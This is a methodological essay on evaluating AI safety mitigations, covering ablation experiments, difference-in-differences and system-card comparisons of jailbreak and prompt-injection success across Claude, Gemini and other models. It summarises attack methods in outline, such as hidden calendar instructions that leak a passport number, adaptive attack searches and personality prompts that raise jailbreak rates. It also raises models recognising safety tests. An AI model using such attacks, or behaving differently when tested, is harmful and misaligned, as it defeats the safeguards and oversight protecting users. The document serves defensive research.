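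This shows that the system was hard to break, but not how much the classifiers contributed, because nobody attacked the model without them. The researchers therefore replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts on four set-ups:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
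| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

At face value, the classifiers lowered attack success by 13.5 points and safety training lowered it by 2. But the attackers had adapted only to the system in the bottom row. The model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, which is surprisingly low. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. People attacking the unprotected model wouldn't have needed to do that, and would probably have succeeded far more often. So this replay probably understates the mitigation's effect, whereas replaying old attacks on a new version usually makes that version look stronger than it is.

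In a separate automated test, improved classifiers lowered the success rate of jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. The test used only prompts that had worked on a model without safety training, which excluded prompts too garbled to work on any model. Some prompts used tricks designed to get past classifiers, but no attacker searched for new tricks with or without the improved classifiers, so the effect could be smaller against attackers who adapt.

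The classifiers that withstood the human attackers also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made the system impractical. Blocking 44% of prompts at random would have lowered the 14% rate only to about 8%, so indiscriminate refusal can't explain the fall to 0.5%. The improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, although they wrongly flagged 26% of a set of difficult chemistry questions. The human attackers never targeted these improved classifiers, so the best evidence of robustness and the low refusal figure come from different systems.

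In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people make new attacks on four later filter systems. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Filter system | Vulnerabilities found | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
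|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe inside the model, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Attackers could adapt to every system, and the newer filters didn't gain their advantage by refusing more harmless requests. For the first two systems, the researchers set the thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. This makes the comparison fairer, because any filter can stop more attacks by blocking more requests overall.

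However, the table only compares filters with one another, because it has no row for a model without one. The underlying model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because the earlier study found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The counts are also small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur by chance about one time in four. The same comparison between the first and last systems gives about one in seven.

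### Eight defences on one Gemini model

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind came closer to the full design in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They added eight defences, one at a time, to the same Gemini 2.0 model and tested whether hidden instructions in a calendar event could make it disclose the user's passport number. An attack counted as successful only if the model issued a working command that contained the number, so the judge was unlikely to mislabel an attack.

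Three automated methods developed attacks against the bare model and then against each defended one. On the bare model, the best method succeeded every time. The table shows the best result among the three methods for each defence:

| Defence | Attacks built without the defence | Attacks built against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 68% | 98% |
| Markers throughout the outside text | 75% | 82% |
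| Paraphrasing of the outside text | 77% | 95% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 99.8% | 75% |
| Model reviews its own answer | 44% | 66% |
| Classifier compares answer with outside text | 68% | 15% |
| Warning at the end of the prompt | 6% | 11% |
| Classifier compares answer with user's request | 0.4% | 3% |

For two of the defences, the new adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the replayed ones. A real attacker could use the older attacks, so the higher figure in each row is the better guide. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the search for new attacks poor feedback without making the model much more secure. An evaluator who ran only that search would conclude that the classifier that checks answers against outside text cut attack success by 85 points, but the replayed attacks show a reduction of at most 32. An on/off experiment should therefore include both replayed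 and adaptive attacks.

Only the last two defences in the table reduced attack success by more than half. The warning tells the model not to reveal private information, which could also hinder users who want to share their own with someone they trust. The researchers measured the effect on harmless requests with an earlier model, Gemini 1.5. The classifier that checks answers against outside text wrongly flagged 82% of harmless email summaries on the smaller version of that model and 31% on the larger one. Paraphrasing and markers barely changed the quality of the summaries. These side effects may be different on Gemini 2.0, since the defences' effectiveness often didn't carry over from Gemini 1.5.

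Google also trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, using attacks from its automated methods. Here the study has only a before-and-after comparison. On 1,799 prompts with attacks built for Gemini 2.0, success fell from 92% to 18%. When the attackers adapted to each version, the results depended heavily on the method and the task:

| Method and task | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
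| Tree search, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Random text added to the attack, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Random text added to the attack, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The training data included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool, which may be why tree search still worked so well on the calendar. Shi and colleagues also think Gemini 2.5's greater capability helped attacks written in ordinary language succeed. If so, the training lowered attack success by more than the observed fall from 100% to 94.6%. To find out how much more, they would need to test a Gemini 2.5 trained without the attacks.

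### When mitigations overlap

The Gemini study also combined the warning with the new version. These are the success rates for tree search on the calendar task:

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The warning lowers attack success by 89 points on the old version and 88 on the new one, so the order in which the warning and the new version are added hardly matters in points. It matters a lot in proportional terms, because the new version cuts attack success by 5% without the warning and by 43% with it. The paper doesn't state whether the researchers built new attacks for the combined defence. If they didn't, the 6.2% success rate against that defence may be too low.

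Two filters that catch the same attacks interact much more strongly. In this invented example, each one works well alone:

| | Without filter B | With filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Without filter A | 40% | 10% |
| With filter A | 10% | 8% |

Suppose the developer starts with both filters and removes each one separately. Attack success rises by only 2 points each time, so neither filter seems to contribute much. Removing both raises it by 32 points. Shapley averaging would credit each filter with 16 points, but the developer needs the whole table to decide what to remove.

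In Anthropic's replay, adding the output classifier to the input classifier lowered attack success by only 1.5 points, but the researchers don't report a result for the output classifier alone. It might have stopped most of the attacks by itself. A second filter helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues combined a small classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. This pair let through fewer attacks than a pair of ordinary classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated.

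*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested every combination of three defences. The system answers questions about British building rules by looking up documents, and the attacker plants documents with false values. The defences interacted so strongly that the experiment couldn't isolate the contribution of each one. Six of the seven defended combinations met the target for low attack success. However, every combination that checked the answer against its cited source met it by refusing 69% to 80% of the questions under attack. This check also lowered accuracy by up to 74 points when there was no attack.

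Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated control rooms, has ten optional safeguards. That makes up to 1,024 combinations, each of which would need its own adaptive attacks. A smaller plan is to test the system with no safeguards, with all of them, with each one alone, and with each one removed in turn. That takes 22 tests and would reveal the problem with filters A and B.

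A condition that combines defences must also include only those tested separately. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tests two kinds of defence separately, then both together with two extra controls, so the combined result can't show how the original two interact.

### What "off" means

Even turning off a filter can be ambiguous if the filter is one stage in a chain. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a system that checks the requests an AI agent sends to outside tools. Simple rules handle the clear cases and pass borderline ones to a classifier. If the classifier is off, the system still has to handle the borderline requests, and it could let them all through, block them all or leave them to another rule.

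The researchers ran 25,000 prompts through the system and counted how many decisions changed when they switched the classifier off. The count ranged from 12 to 674, depending on how they defined "off". They then left everything in place but replaced the classifier's verdict with a fixed one, which showed that its verdicts could change at most 152 decisions. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one made almost no difference, because the system blocked most borderline requests regardless of the classifier's verdict.

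Removing the whole stage shows what the system would do without it, while holding the classifier's verdict constant shows how much the classifier's judgement matters. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş looked at 19 layered defences and found that the evaluations of 16 measured parts' contributions by removing or isolating them, but only one fully explained what happened to the requests that the missing part would have handled.

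### Other changes in the same release

Without an on/off experiment, an evaluator has to consider what else changed in the new version. It may refuse more requests of every kind, as Fable 5 may have done with its many empty replies. The evaluator can check this by making the old version equally cautious, for example by lowering its filter's threshold until it refuses as many harmless requests as the new one. If attacks still succeed less often on the new version, greater caution alone can't explain the fall.

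Changes in capability can raise or lower attack success. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were usually harder to jailbreak. But Google's team tested successive versions of Gemini from early 2024 and saw no comparable improvement in resistance to prompt injection. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

A mitigation can also reduce what attackers gain from a successful attack. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer to get past filters. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and 49% with the other. A judge that marks only success or failure could miss this benefit, because it may count a harmful answer as a success even if the disguise has introduced mistakes.

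Ordinary settings can affect attack success more than a mitigation does. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024 with three attack methods. They built each attack against the model's default set-up, then replayed it after adding a system prompt unrelated to safety, such as a description of a conscientious personality. That prompt raised one attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. Another personality prompt lowered a different attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%.

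For 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one of five personality prompts led to a higher attack success rate than the default prompt. Some of these increases may be luck, since each rate comes from only 50 requests and the comparison picks the highest of five. But a rise from 1 success to 29 is far too large to be luck. The falls are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't adapt the attacks to the new prompts, so the attacks may have become less effective only because they were out of date. A developer who rewrites the default system prompt between releases could therefore see a large change in attack success with no change in the model. Evaluators can check for this by testing both model versions with each version's default prompt.

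The new version may also be better at recognising tests. If it refuses a harmful request because the prompt looks like a safety test, attack success will fall in the evaluation but not in real use. Turning a filter on and off doesn't solve this, because the model behind it may recognise the test in both conditions.

An evaluator can measure the effect of a model recognizing tests by suppressing that recognition and repeating the test. The evaluator can rewrite the prompts to resemble real use. Developers can also try to find and weaken the internal activity that accompanies recognition. Suppose attack success normally falls from 40% on the old version to 10% on the new one, but from 41% to 18% when recognition is suppressed. The fall shrinks from 30 points to 23, so better recognition of tests accounts for about 7 of the original 30 points.

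Weakening internal activity could also damage the model's ability to refuse. Park and colleagues found that activity just before a model answers strongly predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed, so a careless change to that activity could raise attack success for reasons unrelated to tests. The developer should therefore make an equally large change to some unrelated activity and check that attack success stays the same.

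## Difference-in-differences when no clean experiment exists

When evaluators can't run an experiment with the mitigation on and off, they often still know which attacks it targets. If those attacks now succeed much less often while other attacks succeed about as often as before, the mitigation is a more likely cause than a change that affects every attack, such as a general increase in refusals. Difference-in-differences estimates the mitigation's effect by subtracting the change in the success rate of the other attacks (the untreated group) from the change for the targeted attacks (the treated group) over the same period.

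### From the minimum wage to attack success

The method's best-known early use is a study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum wage in April 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger telephoned fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the increase. Employment per restaurant rose by about 0.6 full-time jobs in New Jersey and fell by about 2.2 in Pennsylvania. Whatever reduced employment in Pennsylvania had probably affected New Jersey too, so Card and Krueger subtracted Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's and estimated that the higher minimum wage had added about 2.8 jobs per restaurant.

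*Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls difference-in-differences arguably the most popular design for studies without randomly assigned treatment. The method has also spread to medicine. Feng, Ganguli and colleagues (2025) searched a medical database for the term and found 841 results for 2024, up from 2 for 2000 (*Difference-in-Differences for Health Policy and Practice*).

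With AI versions, the treated group is the family of attacks that the mitigation targets, and the control group is a family that it doesn't target. Let R(v, T, s) be the true success rate of targeted attacks adapted to version v, and R(v, C, s) the same for the control family. The estimated effect of the mitigation is

[R(old, T, s) − R(new, T, s)] − [R(old, C, s) − R(new, C, s)]

Suppose a developer trains the new version to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, but does nothing specific about users who try to persuade the model. These rates are invented:

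| Attack family | Old version | New version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (targeted) | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Persuasion (control) | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

The estimated effect is 30 − 10 = 20 points. The 10-point fall in the control family is an estimate of the effect of everything else that changed between the versions. Nobody built the twin without the mitigation, but the method implies that hidden instructions would have succeeded on it 40% of the time.

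The 20 points apply only to the targeted family. If hidden instructions make up 30% of the attacks in a benchmark, the mitigation lowers the benchmark's overall success rate by 6 points.

The estimate is also less precise than a simple before-and-after comparison, because it combines four measured rates instead of two. If each rate is measured on a separate list of 200 goals, the margin of error is about 9 points on the 30-point fall and about 13 points on the 20-point estimate.

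Subtracting a control group doesn't repair a poor measurement, as later work on the minimum wage study showed. David Neumark and William Wascher collected payroll records from 230 restaurants for *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*. In the full sample, the standard deviation of the change in employment was three times as large in the study's telephone data as in the payroll data. The payroll data suggested that the increase had reduced employment. *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (Card and Krueger, 1998) then found that trends in the payroll data depended on whether a firm reported weekly, fortnightly or monthly. After adjusting for that, Card and Krueger found that hours of work had grown equally in the two states.

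Judge error can also bias the estimate if it differs between families. If the judge misses 10 points of success on the new version in both families, the error cancels, but if it misses them only in the targeted family, the estimate overstates the mitigation's effect by 10 points.

### Would both families have changed equally?

The method depends above all on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed equally without the treatment. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that the treated group may differ from the control group in lasting ways, provided these differences matter equally in both periods. So it isn't a problem in itself if the treated family of attacks has always worked better than the control family.

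Another change in the same release causes a problem if it affects one family more than the other. Greater capability could do this, because it seems to help models resist jailbreaks but sometimes makes them follow hidden instructions more reliably.

Chang and colleagues, who compared which jailbreaks work on which models, found that a change in safety data can affect collections of jailbreaks very unequally. They looked at pairs of models that shared one pretraining run but had different safety data, and compared them with pairs that had separate runs of the same recipe and the same safety data. The table gives the correlation between the two models' weaknesses:

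| Collection | Same run, different safety data | Separate runs, same safety data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,212 jailbreaks written by people | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak | 0.39 | 0.85 |

The new safety data greatly changed which WildJailbreak prompts worked but barely changed which of the human jailbreaks did. An evaluator who used one collection as the control for the other would be assuming, doubtfully, that success rates on both would have changed by similar amounts without the mitigation. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from three base models and one alternative set of safety data, and the researchers split the results by collection only after seeing them. The correlations also reflect which prompts work rather than how many, so the overall success rates might still have moved together.

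Researchers usually check for parallel trends by looking at earlier periods. If the two families' success rates rose and fell together over the last four releases, they would probably have done so again without the mitigation. But many researchers test for a difference in earlier trends, find nothing statistically significant and conclude that the trends were parallel. Roth and colleagues point out that these tests often have little chance of detecting a real difference. In the example with 200 goals per rate, a 6-point difference in trends would be statistically significant only about 15% of the time. Feng and colleagues reviewed 42 medical papers that used difference-in-differences. Two-thirds relied on such tests, and none calculated how likely its test was to detect a difference in trends.

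A more cautious approach is to ask how wrong the assumption could be. Suppose that, over the previous four releases, the falls in the two families never differed by more than 6 points. If the difference this time would also have been at most 6 points without the mitigation, the 20-point estimate becomes a range of 14 to 26 points, before allowing for sampling error. If the earlier falls had differed by up to 25 points, the estimate wouldn't show that the mitigation helped. None of the 42 medical papers calculated such bounds.

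These checks are harder for AI releases than for state laws. New Jersey had a period with no new minimum wage, but a developer probably added some mitigation to every earlier release, so the earlier trends include the effects of other treatments. An evaluator should at least leave out the releases whose mitigations targeted either of the two families.

### When the old version already has some of the treatment

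The method also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the treatment has no effect before it starts. This assumption fails if, for example, restaurants stop hiring as soon as they hear that the minimum wage will rise.

Developers can break it by training on the attacks earlier than they announce. Suppose the developer in the example had already included some hidden instructions in the old version's training, and that this had lowered the success rate of those attacks from 60% to 50%. The method would still estimate an effect of 20 points, because it starts from 50%, but the effect compared with no such training is 30 points. The estimate is correct for the latest round of training but too low for all the training on these attacks.

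Updates between named releases have the same effect. A developer may adjust its filters every week and credit the improvement to a mitigation it announces at the end of the year. If the evaluator measured the old version in November, that measurement may already include most of the improvement.

Choosing an older version as the baseline reduces this problem, but it also gives the developer more time to change other things, so parallel trends become less plausible. Developers can help by publishing the date they first trained on each family of attacks, which outsiders otherwise have to guess.

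### Protection and attackers that spill over

Difference-in-differences also assumes that the treatment doesn't affect the control group. With attacks, this assumption can fail in two ways, which bias the estimate in opposite directions.

The mitigation may also protect against the control family. A model trained to ignore instructions in web pages may resist persuasion better too. Suppose the mitigation caused 8 of the 10 points by which persuasion fell, and other changes caused 2. The mitigation's true effect on hidden instructions is then 30 − 2 = 28 points, but the estimate is still 30 − 10 = 20. The more a mitigation protects against the control family, the more this method underestimates its effect.

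Attackers may also move to the control family. If hidden instructions stop working, people may put their extra time into persuasion and get better at it. Suppose this raises the success rate of persuasion on the new version from 30% to 36%. The fall in persuasion's success rate between versions then shrinks from 10 points to 4, and the estimated effect of the mitigation grows from 20 points to 26, although the mitigation is no better. Evaluators can prevent this in their own tests by fixing the attempt budget for each family, but not in a competition where people choose their attacks or in records of real misuse.

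Both problems make it hard to choose a control family. Attacks that closely resemble the targeted ones are likely to respond to other changes in the same way, which supports parallel trends, but the mitigation is also likely to stop some of them. Very different attacks avoid the spillover, but their success rates may follow a different trend.

Using several control families is better than searching for a perfect one. An evaluator might expect greater general caution to lower attack success most for persuasion, less for hidden instructions and least for encoded requests. If so, using persuasion as the control for hidden instructions gives an estimate that is too low, and using encoded requests gives one that is too high, so the true effect should lie between them. Roth and colleagues describe formal methods based on this idea.

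### Points or ratios

Suppose the success rate of targeted attacks falls from 40% to 20% while that of control attacks falls from 10% to 5%. In percentage points, the targeted rate fell by 20 and the control rate by 5, so the estimated effect of the mitigation is a 15-point fall. In ratios, both rates halved, so the estimated effect is zero.

Both calculations are correct. They differ in what they assume would have happened to the targeted attacks without the mitigation:

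| Assumed effect of the other changes | Targeted attacks without the mitigation | Estimated effect of the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Both families lose the same number of points | 35% | 15 points |
| Both families' odds fall by the same proportion | 24% | 4 points |
| Both families' rates fall by the same proportion | 20% | 0 points |

Testing more goals wouldn't reveal which row is right. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) gives the conditions under which parallel trends hold on every scale: the treatment is as good as random, nothing would have changed over time without it, or the population is a mixture of two groups that each meet one of these conditions. Developers don't choose at random which attacks to train against, and models change a lot between releases, so evaluators have to justify the scale they use.

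The paper treats yes-or-no outcomes as a special case, in which parallel trends survive any recoding of the two outcomes, for example scoring a success as 10 instead of 1. Attack success is a yes-or-no outcome, but the answer still depends on whether we take ratios of the two groups' success rates, because doing so does not recode individual outcomes.

The choice between ratios and percentage points depends on how the other changes work. If the new version refuses a random half of all requests, the success rate of every attack family will halve, and ratios are the right choice. If the developer removed some dangerous knowledge, making 5% of the goals impossible under any attack, percentage points may be closer to the truth.

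Sometimes the data rule out a scale, as when subtracting points gave an impossible −5% in the example of linked test editions. Similarly, when Roth and Sant'Anna applied the method to the number of workers at each wage level between 2007 and 2015, it predicted negative employment for wages of about $5 to $7 an hour.

Evaluators can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing a control family that succeeds about as often as the targeted one on the old version. When the two starting rates are equal, every row of the table gives the same answer. If no such family exists, they should report the result on more than one scale.

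### One release is one case

A margin of error based on the number of goals can make the estimate look more certain than it is. The ordinary formulas assume many treated and many untreated groups, such as dozens of states on each side, but an evaluator studying one release often has one targeted family and one control family. If something unrelated to the mitigation made persuasion unusually successful on this release, testing 2,000 goals instead of 200 would only measure that effect more precisely. Feng and colleagues warn that when a policy applies to a whole group, data on individuals add little statistical power.

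A simple alternative is to treat each untargeted family in turn as if it were the targeted one, and compare the falls. Suppose an evaluator tests ten families of attacks, one of which the mitigation targets. If the targeted family fell by 30 points and the other nine fell by between 2 and 12, the mitigation is a good explanation. If two of the other nine also fell by about 30 points, large falls are common and the evidence is weak. Even if the mitigation had no effect, the targeted family would fall the most one time in ten by chance, so stronger evidence requires more families or more releases.

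Several developers might adopt the same mitigation at different times, which provides more cases but adds another source of bias. Suppose company A starts training on hidden instructions in January and company B in June. In June, A's models are a poor control for B's, because A's training may still be improving them. Subtracting A's continuing progress makes B's mitigation look less effective, or even harmful. Roth and colleagues call such comparisons "forbidden" and show that a standard regression can include them without the researcher noticing. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing B only with companies that haven't yet adopted the mitigation.

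### Using the method during training

Parallel trends are much easier to defend when examples are chosen for treatment at random, as often happens in model training. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this to measure how much language models memorise. It defines memorisation as the effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict that text. Measuring this directly would require a second model trained without the text.

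Instead, they used Pythia, a series of open models whose developers saved many copies, called checkpoints, during training. The treated group is a batch of texts that the model trained on at step g, and the control group is a set of texts that it never trained on. For each text, they calculated the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. If Ȳ(c) is the average at checkpoint c, then

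memorisation = [Ȳ(c) − Ȳ(g − 1)] for the trained batch − [Ȳ(c) − Ȳ(g − 1)] for the untrained texts

The model gets better at predicting all kinds of text as training goes on, and the second bracket removes this general improvement. The no-anticipation assumption is also reasonable here, because training on a batch can't affect checkpoints saved earlier.

When the training texts and the held-out texts are random samples from one source, comparing them after training is enough. Lesci and colleagues still prefer difference-in-differences because it is usually more precise and tolerates lasting differences between the two groups, such as those that arise when a developer removes duplicates from only the training texts.

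They found that larger models memorise more strongly and for longer. Memorisation also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the model, and on when in training the model sees the text. The patterns were similar across model sizes, so researchers could use small models to predict memorisation in larger ones.

A developer could do the same with safety training by randomly holding back some attack prompts and testing checkpoints before and after the model trains on the rest. But this would measure only the extra resistance to the prompts in the training data, because any protection that extended to the held-back prompts would lower attack success in both groups and cancel out. The result would be useful for measuring memorisation, but it could be close to zero even for an excellent mitigation.

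### Did newer models learn the benchmark?

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of jailbreaks, shows how much these assumptions matter. The study tested 13 attack methods on ten models, using 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The most robust newer models resisted the attacks far better than the older ones. Because developers could have trained the newer models on HarmBench, the researchers also ran the attacks on nine of the models with new goals that overlap as little as possible with the benchmark.

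This allows a form of difference-in-differences in which the two lists of goals take the place of the two periods. If the newer models' advantage is smaller on the new goals, the lost part may come from exposure to HarmBench. Xu and colleagues don't make this calculation for all nine models. The averages below come from the rates they print for each attack, with equal weight for all 13:

| Model | Group in the paper | HarmBench goals | New goals |
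|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | 59.2% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Older | 56.6% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Older | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Older | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Newer | 35.1% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Newer | 61.6% | 60.6% |
| o1-mini | Newer | 16.8% | 26.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | 23.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Newer | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| **Average of the four older models** | | 54.9% | 48.4% |
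| **Average of the five newer models** | | 39.7% | 42.5% |

The gap between the groups shrinks from 15.2 points on HarmBench to 5.8 on the new goals. At face value, about three-fifths of the newer models' advantage on HarmBench (9.4 points) does not carry over to the new goals.

Xu and colleagues reach a very different conclusion, that the newer models' improvement is mostly real. They compare two older models (Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B) with two newer ones (o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and report a gain of 40.2 percentage points on HarmBench and 36.0 on the new goals. By this calculation, only 4.2 points of the gain are specific to the benchmark.

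The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. On HarmBench, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the two most robust models in the study. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B are about as easy to attack as the older models, so including them shrinks the overall gap. A similar number of benchmark-specific points then makes up a much larger share of that gap.

The numbers themselves also differ. The paper prints the results for the new goals in one table for nine models, and again for four of these models in a table about a further experiment. For Qwen2.5-7B, all 13 rates differ between the two tables, and one attack succeeds 6% of the time in the first and 52% in the second. They may come from separate runs. Some of the HarmBench rates differ too. The next table shows how the choices affect the result:

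| Comparison | Gap on HarmBench | Gap on new goals | Specific to HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models, main tables | 15.2 points | 5.8 points | 9.4 points (62%) |
| The paper's four models, main tables | 39.4 points | 31.6 points | 7.8 points (20%) |
| The paper's four models, later table | 40.2 points | 36.0 points | 4.2 points (11%) |

The labels "older" and "newer" are also doubtful. The paper describes the older models as released before HarmBench, which appeared in early 2024. This is true of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, but Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1-mini. HarmBench could therefore have influenced the training of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Moving these two into the newer group gives a gap of 18.3 points on HarmBench and 9.8 on the new goals, so the benchmark-specific part is 8.5 points,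 a little under half of the HarmBench gap.

Some of this difference could be due to chance. The new-goal rates are nearly all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 goals, so a single rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Averaging over 13 attacks reduces this error less than it would if the attacks didn't all use the same goals. However, attack success fell more on each of the four older models than on any newer model. With the paper's grouping, this would happen by chance one time in 126. With Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in the newer group, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 12.

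Two odd results on Qwen2.5-Max also contribute to the 9.4 points, which fall to about 7 without them. Two attacks never succeeded on HarmBench but succeeded 74% and 66% of the time on the new goals. One of them had succeeded at least 27% of the time on every other model. Qwen2.5-Max may have had a filter that recognised HarmBench requests, which would be a clear case of exposure, or something may have gone wrong in the test.

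The calculation also assumes parallel trends, meaning that without any exposure, the change of goals would have affected both groups equally. But the new goals may suit some models better than others. If the new goals require more technical detail, for example, a small older model may fail to give a useful answer where a large newer one succeeds. The newer models' advantage would then shrink even if no developer had trained on HarmBench.

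Xu and colleagues also tested exposure directly, by training the two older models on HarmBench and attacking them again:

| | HarmBench goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same models after training on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| Two newer models | 19.8% | 22.8% |

The trained models were still easier to attack than the two newer ones, and the researchers conclude that better safety methods explain most of the recent gains. The experiment shows that this kind of exposure couldn't produce the whole gap, but it did reproduce 27.9 of the 40.2 points on HarmBench, more than two-thirds. Training an old model directly on a benchmark is a much stronger treatment than having the benchmark somewhere in a huge collection of web pages, so exposure didn't necessarily cause two-thirds of the newer models' advantage.

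The experiment also tests the no-spillover assumption, which fails badly. Training on HarmBench lowered attack success by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on goals that the models had not trained on. Difference-in-differences would therefore put the effect of the training on HarmBench attack success at 1.8 points instead of 27.9. A small difference in results between the two lists of goals is thus weak evidence that newer models didn't train on HarmBench.

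The 13 rates for the trained Qwen model on the new goals are identical to those for the trained Mistral model on HarmBench, so one column is probably a copying error. If the Qwen column is wrong, only Mistral has usable figures for both lists, and its rate fell by 35 points on HarmBench and 18 on the new goals. If the Mistral column is wrong, only Qwen does, and its rate fell by 20 points on HarmBench and 34 on the new goals. The benefit clearly extends to new goals in either case, but its size is uncertain.

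The improvement of o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet over the older models seems mostly real, in that it extends to goals outside the benchmark, whichever of the paper's tables one uses. Not all newer models improved, since DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were no harder to attack than the older ones on either list. The cause of the improvement also remains uncertain. Training on public harmful requests can make a model more robust to new ones, so part of a real gain could have come from training on the benchmark itself.

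## What release reports and live use show

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card, a report on how the model did in safety tests. Many claims that attacks succeed less often on a new version come from these cards. Outsiders can rarely rerun the tests, so they have to work out from the card what the developer kept the same between versions.

Anthropic's cards are the easiest to check this way. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared three developers and found that only Anthropic published success rates for up to 200 attempts, and rates with and without safeguards.

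### Three claims about Claude

Several of these cards use Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. In the coding test, Shade hides instructions in material that a coding agent reads. The table shows three comparisons, from the cards Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 5 (July 2026) and Fable 5.1 (September 2026). All the models could reason before answering.

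| | Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that succeeded | 17.7% → 0.3% | 7.0% → 0.6% | 86.9% → 56.9% |
| Goals reached within 200 attempts | 70% → 10% | 58% → 33% | 100% → 95% |
| Attacker | Shade for both | Shade for both, trained on earlier models | A stronger Shade for both |
| Attempt budget | Same | Same | Same |
| Judge | Not described | Not described | Not described |
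| Safeguards | None | None | Filters that pass some requests to Opus 4.8 |
| What changed | Model line and training | Training | Training and the filters' effect |

In the first comparison, Opus 4.5 was much harder for Shade to break than Sonnet 4.5. Neither model had filters, so filters can't explain the difference. But Opus is Anthropic's larger and more capable line, so this isn't a comparison of successive versions of one model. The difference could be due to greater capability, safety training or something else.

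For Opus 5, the share of successful attempts fell twelvefold, while the number of goals reached fell only from 23 to 13 out of 40. Gray Swan had trained the attacker, Shade, against earlier models, so the result shows that Opus 5 was more robust against an attacker that had learned on its predecessors. Two months later, a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded on 91% of attempts against Opus 5 and reached all 40 goals. Anthropic doesn't report a test of Opus 4.8 against this version, so it's unclear how much of the July improvement would remain.

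The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also depends on the attacker. The older Shade attacker succeeded on 9.7% of attempts against Fable 5 and 9.3% against Fable 5.1, but with the stronger one, the gap was 30 percentage points. Anthropic attributes this larger gap almost entirely to a filter for cybersecurity misuse. When the filter detects a risky request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks came through these requests rather than the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

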